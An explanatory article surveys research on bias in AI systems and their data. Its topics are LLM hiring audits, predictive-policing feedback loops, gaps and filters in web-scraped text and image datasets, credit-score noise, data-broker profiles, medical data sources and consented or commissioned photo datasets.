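An association inside a model doesn't necessarily affect its decisions, so auditors test the decisions by giving the model pairs of applications that differ only in a name or another sign of identity. They borrowed this method from economists, who use it to test human employers. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

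Some early audits of language models found bias in the same direction. In 2024, University of Washington researchers found that three models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

More recent models often favour Black and female candidates instead. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to advance candidates to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles per model to test for racial bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names or men. Most of them showed a significant preference for Black names, of up to 3.01 points, and for women, of up to 5.80. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

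Other audits have found broadly similar results. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models rating applicants for teaching jobs slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models scored Japanese résumés higher on average when they had a woman's name, although the difference for Llama 3.3 was not statistically significant. But the direction of the bias is not always the same for race and gender. An and colleagues (2025), summarising their experiment in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, report that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

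A model's bias can also depend on the details in its prompt. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions not to discriminate nearly eliminated bias when the prompts were simple. But when they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written explanations never mentioned race or gender.

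The kind of output a model must produce also matters. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries in the role of an ordinary recruiter and of a senior one. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The versions differed in their descriptions as well as in names and pronouns, with men more often "decisive" and women more often "empathetic". In a separate test on 300 résumés, changing only the descriptions to male-coded wording raised the estimates in all eight cases. Changing only the name, title and pronouns to a man's raised them in four.

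Gaebler and colleagues suspect that newer models started favouring women and Black candidates because of post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to behave as they want, including by correcting its biases. Gao and colleagues prefer the same explanation. It is plausible, but neither audit tested it, and Gao and colleagues audited only one model from 2023. Still, the results show that a bias in old text doesn't reliably predict how a finished model will treat applicants.

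These audits also tested general-purpose models in simulated hiring tasks, so they provide little evidence about tools built from an employer's own hiring decisions. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, according to Gao and colleagues. The court has not yet decided whether the claims are true. Human review may not catch such bias. In another University of Washington study, 528 people choosing job candidates showed little bias on their own but mirrored the bias of a simulated AI system when given its recommendations.

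### Feedback loops in policing

Police often find crime where they look for it, so their records partly reflect where they patrol. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied what happens when police use these records to plan more patrols. They compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but two mostly non-White, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest.

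Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime prediction software, on Oakland's drug crime records. Police following its predictions would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if police found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As these crimes entered the records, the algorithm predicted an ever larger share of crime in the places it had already targeted.

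Ensign and colleagues used a simple model to show why. Each day, one officer visits area A or area B, with probabilities equal to each area's share of the recorded crimes. If the officer finds a crime, it goes into the records. Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. If B currently has a share $x$ of the records, its expected share of newly recorded crimes is

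$$\frac{0.11x}{0.11x + 0.10(1-x)}.$$

When $x$ is 50%, this is 52.4%. B's share of the records therefore tends to rise, which sends the officer to B more often and raises B's share of the new records further. In the long run, all patrols go to B, even though B has only slightly more crime. If the areas have equal crime rates, the split depends on the starting records and chance, and the model never learns that the rates are equal.

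Crimes reported by residents weaken this loop because they don't depend on where the officer goes. In the same example, a fair split would give B 52.4% of patrols. If reports are accurate, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% when reports count for half the weight in the data and 62.4% when they count for a tenth. But reports may not be accurate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which the models predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less crime, whatever the actual crime rate.

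As The Markup (2021) noted, Lum and Isaac's study did not use predictions that PredPol had actually given to police. The study also examined drug crime, which PredPol didn't predict. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explained that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison, and that their argument applies to any police records that cover some places better than others.

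In a Los Angeles field trial, officers in three police divisions received patrol maps drawn by either the software's algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between the two. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car crimes, which should weaken a feedback loop. But the comparison can't show whether the analysts' patrols were already biased, and switching maps daily doesn't test the effect of using one method for years. Several researchers on the 2015 study that first reported the software's performance in field trials also had a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*.

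Which neighbourhoods a feedback loop sends more police to also depends on the city. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops in both predictive policing and hot spot policing, an older approach that uses simpler statistics. Predictive policing was fairer on average over that period, but its bias grew faster. The algorithms sometimes sent more police to White neighbourhoods.

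Similar problems can arise wherever past decisions determine what gets recorded, as in the welfare investigations Amsterdam used to build a fraud model. They can also arise when new models learn from the output of old ones.

### Should a model predict the world as it is?

One objection to correcting for past discrimination is that a model should predict the world as it is, even if the world is unfair. Ignoring accurate predictions can do harm too. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent if they did not act on an accurate crime forecast for fear of bias.

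This is a poor defence of the hiring model, which predicted what managers would do rather than who was qualified. The health software likewise predicted spending, although its users wanted to find sick patients. In both cases, someone who cares about accuracy should want a better label.

The objection is stronger when the label is accurate. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of employers who discriminate against disabled people, which makes it harder for disabled people to repay loans. A model that predicts more defaults among disabled applicants might then be correct, and a lender that ignored its predictions could lose money.

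The usual reply is that an accurate prediction can still lead to an unfair decision about who gets loans, jobs or care. If a lender rejects people because discrimination has left them poorer, it adds to the disadvantage that the model detected. The lender could instead offer a smaller loan or a longer repayment period, without pretending the risk is lower than it is. Similarly, an employer that correctly predicts that fewer women have the right training could train those who lack it instead of turning them away.

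## Who is missing from data scraped from the web?

Data scraped from the web can leave people out altogether, whereas an employer's old hiring records at least include the women its managers turned down. Some people never publish anything online. Crawlers miss some of the pages that do exist, site owners block them from others, and developers then discard most of what is left. Each of these steps excludes some groups more than others.

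### Who writes the web

People without internet access write none of the web, and much of what everyone else writes is in private messages or behind logins, where crawlers can't copy it. The people whose writing is scraped are an unusual group. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on the sources that developers have long treated as good training text. Wikipedia still has a persistent gender imbalance among its editors, and few of them live in rural areas. Developers have also chosen web pages using links from Reddit, a discussion site where 71% of users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29 in 2016. Racial minorities made up 17% of American newsroom staff in 2018, compared with 37% of the population.

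About half of the web is in English, far more than the share of the world's people who speak it. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that 50.5% of the million most visited websites used mainly English, followed by Japanese at 6.2% and Spanish at 6.0%. The list of sites was based on visits by Chrome users, so it undercounts Chinese-language sites because Chrome is less common in China. A September 2025 sample of Common Crawl had a similar mix of languages, with more German.

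Even the English text comes mostly from a few countries. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a dataset that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of its pages. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, India hosted 340, the Philippines 10, Pakistan 6 and Nigeria 3, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. The real gap is probably smaller, because publishers in these countries can use servers in the United States.

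Photographs had the same skew. Researchers used ImageNet, a collection of labelled web pictures first released in 2009, for years to train and compare image classifiers. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) tried to work out which countries its 14 million pictures came from. Of those they could locate, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. In Open Images, a newer collection of 9 million pictures, six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60% of the pictures they could locate.

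To see whether this mattered, the researchers asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find online photographs of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled these pictures "chain mail", a kind of armour. In every mistake the researchers examined, the classifier was responding to the man's face, rather than to embroidered clothes that might look like metal. The test may have been too easy, because web searches partly rely on image classifiers and so tend to return pictures that classifiers can already recognise.

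These results are dated because most image models now learn from huge numbers of captioned web pictures instead of ImageNet. Those pictures also have gaps.

### How the web describes people

A group can appear often in the data and still be misrepresented. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, compared more than a million online images with online text for thousands of social categories, such as occupations. The images linked those categories to one gender more strongly than the text did, and women were scarcer in the images than in the text. A follow-up, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), found that online images and videos show women as younger than men across occupations and social roles, with the widest age gap in high-status, well-paid jobs.

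How a dataset portrays a group also depends on which sites the crawler copies. Dodge and colleagues counted the positive and negative words that appeared in the same paragraph as an ethnic group's name in C4. Of the words counted around "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% around "Arab". The difference was only 4.5 percentage points in articles from *The New York Times*, and there was none in articles from Al Jazeera. Losing either outlet would therefore slightly change how the dataset portrays Arabs.

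### Sites that turn crawlers away

Datasets have been losing news outlets since 2023. A website's owner can post a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may copy the site's pages. Nothing forces a crawler to obey, but according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, other researchers have found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl do.

By September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler completely and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked OpenAI's. The differences between news outlets were much larger. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked up 3,668 outlets on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with only 3.7% of those rated low. By political position, the share was 58.0% for neutral outlets,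 19.6% for left-leaning ones and 4.1% for right-leaning ones.

A crawler that obeys these files will collect proportionately more text from unreliable and partisan outlets. Something like this seems to have happened in FineWeb, an English dataset that Hugging Face made from Common Crawl. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of its text from highly factual news outlets fell by 41%, and the share from sites whose readers lean heavily towards one American party rose by 12%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused these changes, but the timing is consistent with that explanation, because in September 2022 politically balanced sites were no more likely than partisan ones to block Common Crawl.

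This can also change how a dataset describes people who are not journalists. On FineWeb's strongly right-leaning sites, "immigrant" tended to appear with "illegal" and "border", and "transgender" with "children" and "school". On the strongly left-leaning sites, "transgender" tended to appear with "rights".

The share of FineWeb's text that a language model rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then, so blocking has not lowered the dataset's quality by every measure. Blocking also affects some developers more than others. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* have licensing deals with OpenAI, so they allow its crawlers and block others. A company that pays for their articles can therefore get them even when they are missing from Common Crawl.

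Website owners have also tried to restrict more of the web than their robots.txt files show. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study by researchers at the Data Provenance Initiative, who trace the origins of AI datasets. *Consent in Crisis* found that robots.txt files restricted about 5% of C4, while websites' terms of service restricted 45%. A crawler cannot easily read terms of service, so much of this text may still end up in training data.

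### Blocklists

Crawled text is full of menus, spam, computer code and pornography, so developers filter it. C4 is an example of the simplest filtering. It started with 1.1 billion pages in English. Its filters deleted lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector rated as less than 99% likely to be English. This and some other cleaning left 395 million pages. Another filter then deleted every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words, which left 365 million.

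The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words. It includes "sex", and any page with a single match is deleted, so pages about sex education are removed along with pornography. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

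Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Many of the deleted pages were pornographic or offensive. But in a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither, and several of these were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

The blocklist also removed pages in some dialects far more often than pages in others. Dodge and colleagues labelled each page's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets to recognise words typical of areas with many Black, Hispanic or White residents.

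| Dialect label | Pages removed by the blocklist | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The blocklist explains less of the last column than the large difference in removal rates suggests. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found that African American English made up about one page in 900 of C4 without the blocklist and one in 1,300 with it. Without the blocklist, the dialect would have been more common but still very rare, because few web pages are written in it. Deas and colleagues also think that sources may matter more than filters. The filters they tested mostly gave good scores to transcripts of everyday African American speech, but such transcripts seldom appear online.

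Newer datasets do not represent African American English much better. Deas and colleagues examined 12 of them, using samples for the largest. The dialect made up 0.18% of RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, and 0.007% of the original RedPajama. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only the pages of FineWeb that a model rates as educational, it made up 0.0009%, or about one page in 110,000. The researchers also tested 16 newer filters that use models instead of word lists, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English.

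All of these figures depend on the same labelling program, which is unreliable on web pages. When Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to check a sample from C4, they found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the program had labelled with 50% to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those it had labelled with over 90% confidence. Many of the other texts in that high-confidence group were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% removal rate therefore applies to pages the program labelled as African American English, many of which were not written by Black Americans, and some of which were not written by a person.

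Even the texts that did contain features of the dialect gave a distorted picture of it. The native speakers thought that 51% of those in C4 were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of that 51% seemed to be machine-generated, and others were companies' social media posts imitating Black speech. About 12% of the pages the program had labelled shared phrases with hip hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but aren't how most people talk to a chatbot. The checkers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, though they rarely agreed on which ones. The version of C4 without the blocklist had more such texts, so the blocklist removed some of them, as intended.

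### Quality classifiers

A blocklist looks for bad pages. A quality classifier looks for pages that resemble good ones, and somebody has to decide what counts as good. For GPT-3, the 2020 language model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. It trained a classifier to tell these apart from random pages in Common Crawl. The classifier gives each page a score:

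$$P(\text{high quality}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots)}}$$

Here $x_1$, $x_2$ and so on record how often particular words appear, $b$ is a constant, and the $w$'s are weights set in training. The weights are positive for words more common in the reference texts and negative for words more common on ordinary web pages. The formula doesn't measure whether a page is true or well argued. If the sum in the inner brackets is 0, the page scores 50%, and if it is −2, the page scores 12%. OpenAI then sampled pages according to their scores, so a low-scoring page was less likely to get into the training data.

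Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they are all the same kind of writing and each can be matched to census data about its area. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores.

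Each of these effects was modest. With the other factors held constant, doubling local home values raised a newspaper's average score by 1 percentage point, and so did raising the share of adults with degrees by 17 points. But the effects add up. If a school in a completely urban county has four times as many students as one in a completely rural county, local home values four times as high and a share of adults with degrees 34 points higher, its newspaper will score about 12 points more. Still, all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

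Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than ones about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Articles from unreliable news sites scored about as well as those from reliable ones.

Filters also favor some adults' websites over others. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page, used those pages to find out who ran the sites, and put other pages from the sites through ten filters. One was the rebuilt GPT-3 classifier. When the researchers kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages, they kept 38% of those by self-described correspondents, and when they discarded only the lowest-scoring 10%, they lost 33% of those by home inspectors.

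Lucy and colleagues conclude that some quality classifiers largely filter pages by topic. Topics vary with occupation, and the classifiers gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious jobs. Almost all the filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, even when the topic was the same. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because organisations can afford editors.

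### Filters for English

Developers use language detectors to find English text, but these detectors miss a good deal of English from outside the main English-speaking countries. Lucy and colleagues tested four detectors on pages that one of them had already rated as more likely than not to be English. When the researchers discarded the pages that one detector scored lowest, they removed pages from East Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. All four detectors gave Asian pages the lowest scores, even after the researchers accounted for topic and length.

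Some of the pages that failed the test for English were in English but contained local names that confused the detectors. Others gave the same information in two languages. A business in Taipei that publishes in English can fail for either reason. But the filters' scores had no significant relationship with a country's economic output, so this was not simply a bias against poor countries.

Pictures are filtered by the language of their captions. A picture of a Lagos market with a Yoruba caption is therefore more likely to be removed than a picture of a London supermarket with an English one. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects a model by training versions of it on pictures with English captions only, on pictures with captions in any language, and on the second set with every caption translated into English. They gave each version the same amount of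 training, 10 billion examples.

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from homes in 63 countries, along with each family's monthly income. In 2019, DeVries and colleagues used it to show that commercial recognition systems made more mistakes on objects from poorer homes. The gap was still large in 2024, when Pouget and colleagues used the collection in one of their tests. Their English-only model recognised 62.4% of objects from homes with incomes of about $2,000 a month or more, but only 29.9% from homes with less than $200.

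Training on pictures from the whole world, with translated captions, reduced this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4, so the English filter accounts for only about a sixth of it. The rest may come partly from a shortage of pictures from poor households anywhere on the web, and partly from the test, whose labels are based on ImageNet's categories and may suit the contents of richer homes better. The models were also fairly small, and larger ones trained since may do better.

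The filter had a bigger effect on landmark recognition. The English-only model correctly identified 43.8% of landmarks from around the world, while the model trained on translated captions identified 49.5%. The English-only model sometimes mistook foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto.

### Filters that match pictures with captions

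Most captions on the web are poor descriptions of their pictures. Developers often remove the worst ones with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a caption into a list of numbers. Its training made the lists similar when the picture and the caption belong together. The filter calculates

$$\text{score} = \cos(\text{picture}, \text{caption})$$

for each pair and discards those below a cutoff. DataComp, a public project for comparing ways to build image datasets, uses the method to keep the top 30% of a pool of 12.8 billion pairs.

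Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated this filtering step on a sample of 12.8 million pairs. As expected of a model trained on English captions, CLIP kept 48% of the pairs with English ones. English made up 35.5% of the captions before filtering, and these figures suggest it made up roughly 57% afterwards. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people were less likely to pass than those that mentioned other groups.

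The researchers also used face recognition software to guess the gender and age of people in 11,000 pictures that showed a single face. There were 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Because the filter discarded about three quarters of the pictures, a difference of only 3.8 percentage points in pass rates was enough to cause this change. Among people who appeared to be over 20, men passed more often than women, but among children and teenagers, girls passed more often than boys.

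Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification" because the filter removes more of the groups that were already scarce. The pattern did not hold for race, at least by their rough method of guessing it. White people were the majority in the pictures, but pictures of Black people passed the filter most often and pictures of Asian people least often.

These results don't prove that CLIP penalises a group because of who its members are. Sites run by or for some groups may have worse captions, which a filter that matches pictures with captions is supposed to remove. Stock photo sites, whose business depends on customers finding the right picture, had some of the highest pass rates. But some of the differences look more like stereotyping. A caption with "career" or "technology" was more likely to pass if it also mentioned a man, while one with "queen" or "girl" was more likely to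 pass if it also mentioned a woman.

### What filtering gains and costs

Developers filter web data before training models on it because the raw web contains spam and material that nobody should want a model to learn from. Some of this material can survive filtering. An audit of LAION-400M, an image dataset filtered with CLIP, found racist and pornographic content. Good filters also produce better models. When Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web dataset, in 2024, models trained on it beat those trained on any other open web dataset on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

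Filtering can remove discussions of same-sex marriage from one dataset and still leave sexually explicit text in another. DataComp filtered its pool for sexual content before the CLIP step, but Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 6 million captions with sexually explicit text got through, and that 250,000 to 450,000 of those would also pass the CLIP filter.

The evidence that filters improve models is also incomplete. Developers choose filters by how well the resulting models do on standard tests, and Deas and colleagues point out that many of these tests come from sources such as academic exams, which contain very little African American English. A filter can therefore remove nearly all of the dialect without lowering the scores. In Pouget and colleagues' experiment, using only English captions raised accuracy on ImageNet from 68.2% to 70.4%, so a developer who looked only at ImageNet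 would keep the filter and never learn how it affected pictures from elsewhere.

Including more of a group's writing in training data doesn't always benefit its members. Some people don't want companies to train on their work, and a model may repeat private details from it. Deas and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in standard English. A chatbot still needs examples of how those users write in order to understand them, but it doesn't have to reply in the same way.

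Developers can sometimes avoid part of the tradeoff. Pouget and colleagues trained a model mostly on translated captions from around the world, then finished with a short period on English captions only. It matched the English-only model on ImageNet and identified 45.9% of the landmarks, about 2 percentage points more than the English-only model but over 3 points less than the model trained on images from around the world throughout.

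## What biases come with data bought from vendors?

Developers who can't find data about the right people on the web can buy it, but each kind of purchase tends to bring its own bias. Credit bureaus have little data on people who have seldom borrowed. An archive, such as a hospital's scans or a picture library, covers only the places where its owner worked. Photographs made to order come only from people who sign up with the vendor, and paid labels reflect the opinions of the people the vendor hires.

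### Credit files

Credit bureaus collect records of people's debts and repayments and sell them to lenders, usually with a score that predicts whether the person will default. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) asked whether VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American score, works equally well for everyone. They combined credit reports on 50 million people from the bureau TransUnion with property records and a marketing file from another vendor, Infutor.

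Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a mortgage. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on some other debt, such as a car loan or credit card, within two years. By this measure, the score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

The score was noisier for these groups, meaning that it missed people's true risk by more, in both directions. This can hurt good borrowers even if the score is right on average. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model, a lender combines the score with what it knows about similar applicants:

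$$\text{estimated risk} = \frac{h s + h_0 \mu}{h + h_0}.$$

Here $s$ is the risk the score indicates and $\mu$ is the average risk in the applicant's group, both measured in log odds. The weight $h$ is larger when the score is less noisy, and $h_0$ is larger when people in the group are more alike. (Each is 1 divided by a variance.)

Suppose the average applicant has a 12% chance of defaulting, and one applicant's score indicates a 1.8% chance. If the noise in the score has half the standard deviation of true risk, the lender's estimate is 2.7%. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. That much noise raises the lender's estimate to 5.2%, so an applicant with the same score looks about twice as risky. Noise also makes some bad borrowers look safer than they are, so the lender makes more mistakes of both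 kinds.

To find the cause, Blattner and Nelson then trained their own models on the records of 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. The gap in accuracy barely changed when they trained a separate model for each group or gave the groups equal weight.

The main problem was the data in the credit files. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score was also less accurate for people who had seriously defaulted before, another group in which minority applicants were overrepresented. By a rough calculation, these differences in credit files explained about half of the gap.

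Most of the rest of the gap was among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suspected that the bureau was missing payday loans, but adding records of those loans did not narrow the gap. They found some evidence that a first default is harder to predict in these groups, perhaps because their incomes are less stable.

Minority applicants made up 22.9% of the training data, so the models had plenty of examples, but many of those applicants had thin files that contained little information. Chen and colleagues showed that adding more records can't remove this kind of noise. Thin files can also perpetuate past discrimination, because people whom lenders turned down have fewer loans on file, which makes their next score less accurate. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gaps in mortgage approval by about half, though their estimate comes from a simulated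 market and real lenders might respond differently.

### Data brokers' profiles

Credit bureaus mostly record things that happened, while data brokers often guess from people's browsing records which audiences they belong to, then sell those audiences to advertisers. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield tested more than 90 of these audiences from 19 brokers in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (2019).

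The quality of data brokers' profiles varied greatly, and some results were very poor. According to the online research notes *Frontier Papers*, in one test the profiles identified the intended kind of person 24.4% of the time on average. Such people made up 26.5% of the population, so choosing at random would have worked slightly better.

The errors are not spread evenly either. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), by Neumann, Tucker and three other researchers, reports on five field tests and 15 brokers. Sapiezynski (2024), a co-author, says in a summary of the work that accuracy depended mainly on who was being profiled. Brokers were more likely to have a profile of people with higher incomes or in affluent areas, and those profiles were more likely to be accurate. Race, gender and type of job often mattered too, but this varied by country.

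These studies tested advertising, not models trained on the profiles. But a developer who used such profiles as features would get less accurate information about poorer people, which is measurement bias. Discarding everyone without a profile would add representation bias, because poorer people would be discarded more often.

Even data on race is often a guess. Blattner and Nelson used people's names and addresses to infer whether they belonged to a minority. They checked these inferences against mortgage records in which borrowers had reported their own race, and the two matched well, but many buyers have no such records.

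### Hospital records and picture libraries

Developers of medical models depend on hospitals that have digital records and are willing to share or sell them. *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) reviewed 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that had trained diagnostic models on American patients. In 56 of the studies, at least one group of patients could be traced to a particular state. Of these, 22 included patients from California, 15 from Massachusetts and 14 from New York. The next most common state was Pennsylvania, with five.

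According to Stanford HAI, 71% of the 56 studies used patients from at least one of the top three states, and about 60% used patients only from those states. About a fifth of Americans live there. Another 34 states supplied no identifiable group of patients, though some of their residents may have been in the other 18 studies, which used only data pooled from several states.

Kaushal and colleagues warn that diet, weather, chemical exposure and many other factors vary from place to place, so a model trained on patients in these states may not suit patients elsewhere. They surveyed studies and did not test the models, so their figures show where the data came from but not how much less accurate the models are for other patients.

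Some developers have found more varied data. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2021) used scans from 204 cities in 44 states to test software that looks for bleeding in the brain. However, the scans were test data, which can show what kinds of cases are missing from the training data but doesn't add them to it.

More recent reviews have found similar concentrations worldwide. About 75% of public collections of abdominal CT scans come from the United States, Canada and Europe, according to *State of abdominal CT datasets* (2026). *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) looked at participants in studies of medical AI ready for clinical use. Of the 164 patient groups with a known location, 28.7% were in China and 18.9% in the United States. Only 4.9% were in lower-middle-income countries, and none were in low-income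 countries.

A buyer often can't tell who the patients were. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025) reviewed 390 studies of clinical models and found that 84% gave no breakdown by ethnicity and 31% gave none by gender. American studies reported ethnicity more often, but 44% of them left it out.

Licensed pictures also have geographical gaps. In FACET, a set of about 32,000 licensed photographs for testing image models, an estimated 49.8% of the pictures are from Europe and 2.8% are from Africa.

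### Photographs taken to order

A developer who orders new data can at least specify what it should cover. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid the vendor Appen to have people photograph 40 kinds of object, such as stoves, houses and road signs. More than 4,500 workers took 61,940 photographs, split roughly evenly between Africa, East Asia, Southeast Asia, West Asia, Europe, and Central and South America. Each photograph cost $1.08, not including the researchers' time.

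The pictures differed from scraped ones in content as well as location. People tend to upload pictures they think are interesting, while Appen's workers photographed whatever they had at home. The stoves in their pictures looked more used than the ones in ImageNet and included more single-burner and two-burner models. Even when Ramaswamy and colleagues compared pictures of the same kind of object from the same region, a neural network clearly distinguished the paid photographs from those in GeoYFCC, a scraped dataset designed to cover many countries.

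Existing models did worst on the African photographs. CLIP, the OpenAI model that developers also use to filter web pictures, recognised 78.7% of objects in Africa, compared with 85.8% in Europe. Its accuracy on stoves was 95% in the Americas but 67% in East Asia.

To test whether GeoDE pictures would help in training, Ramaswamy and colleagues first trained a classifier's final layer on 38,353 ImageNet pictures. They then replaced 29,820 of those with the same number of GeoDE pictures and trained it again.

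| Test pictures | Accuracy with ImageNet only | Accuracy with ImageNet and GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDE, Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% |
| GeoDE, Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% |
| GeoDE, average of all regions | 66.9% | 87.8% |
| Dollar Street, average | 60% | 69% |

The accuracy gap between Europe and Africa fell from 7.2 percentage points to 3.3. But accuracy also rose by 20 points in Europe, where the original model had done best. Much of the improvement may have come from the model learning what Appen photographs look like, since workers had followed the same instructions for the training and test pictures, which called for one object, in good light, filling at least a quarter of the frame.

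The Dollar Street result is a better guide because other photographers took those pictures. Accuracy on Dollar Street rose by 9 points on average, although it fell from 76% to 68% for dustbins and from 89% to 85% for stoves. In a further experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues added GeoDE pictures from one region at a time. Accuracy rose more in that region than in Europe, so both the regional content and the style helped.

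GeoDE is more balanced than a scraped dataset, but it isn't a random sample of the world's homes. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose countries partly by where Appen already had workers, and most of the African pictures came from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. Workers also needed a phone that could run Appen's app.

The wording of the instructions also affected which images workers sent in. They sent too few of stoves until the researchers defined a stove as any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. Taken literally, that definition leaves out people who cook over wood or charcoal.

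### Sony's consented photographs

Photographs of people raise harder questions of privacy and consent. In November 2025, researchers at Sony AI published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in *Nature*. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas, all of whom agreed to have their images published (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*).

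Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony considered ten vendors, tried six and chose four. Three vendors supplied the images. They recruited adults online and had to tell them beforehand about the pay and the risks, such as someone using their pictures for deepfakes. Participants sent in new or old photographs of themselves and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. Sony told the vendors not to reward people for recruiting others, in case this pressured anyone.

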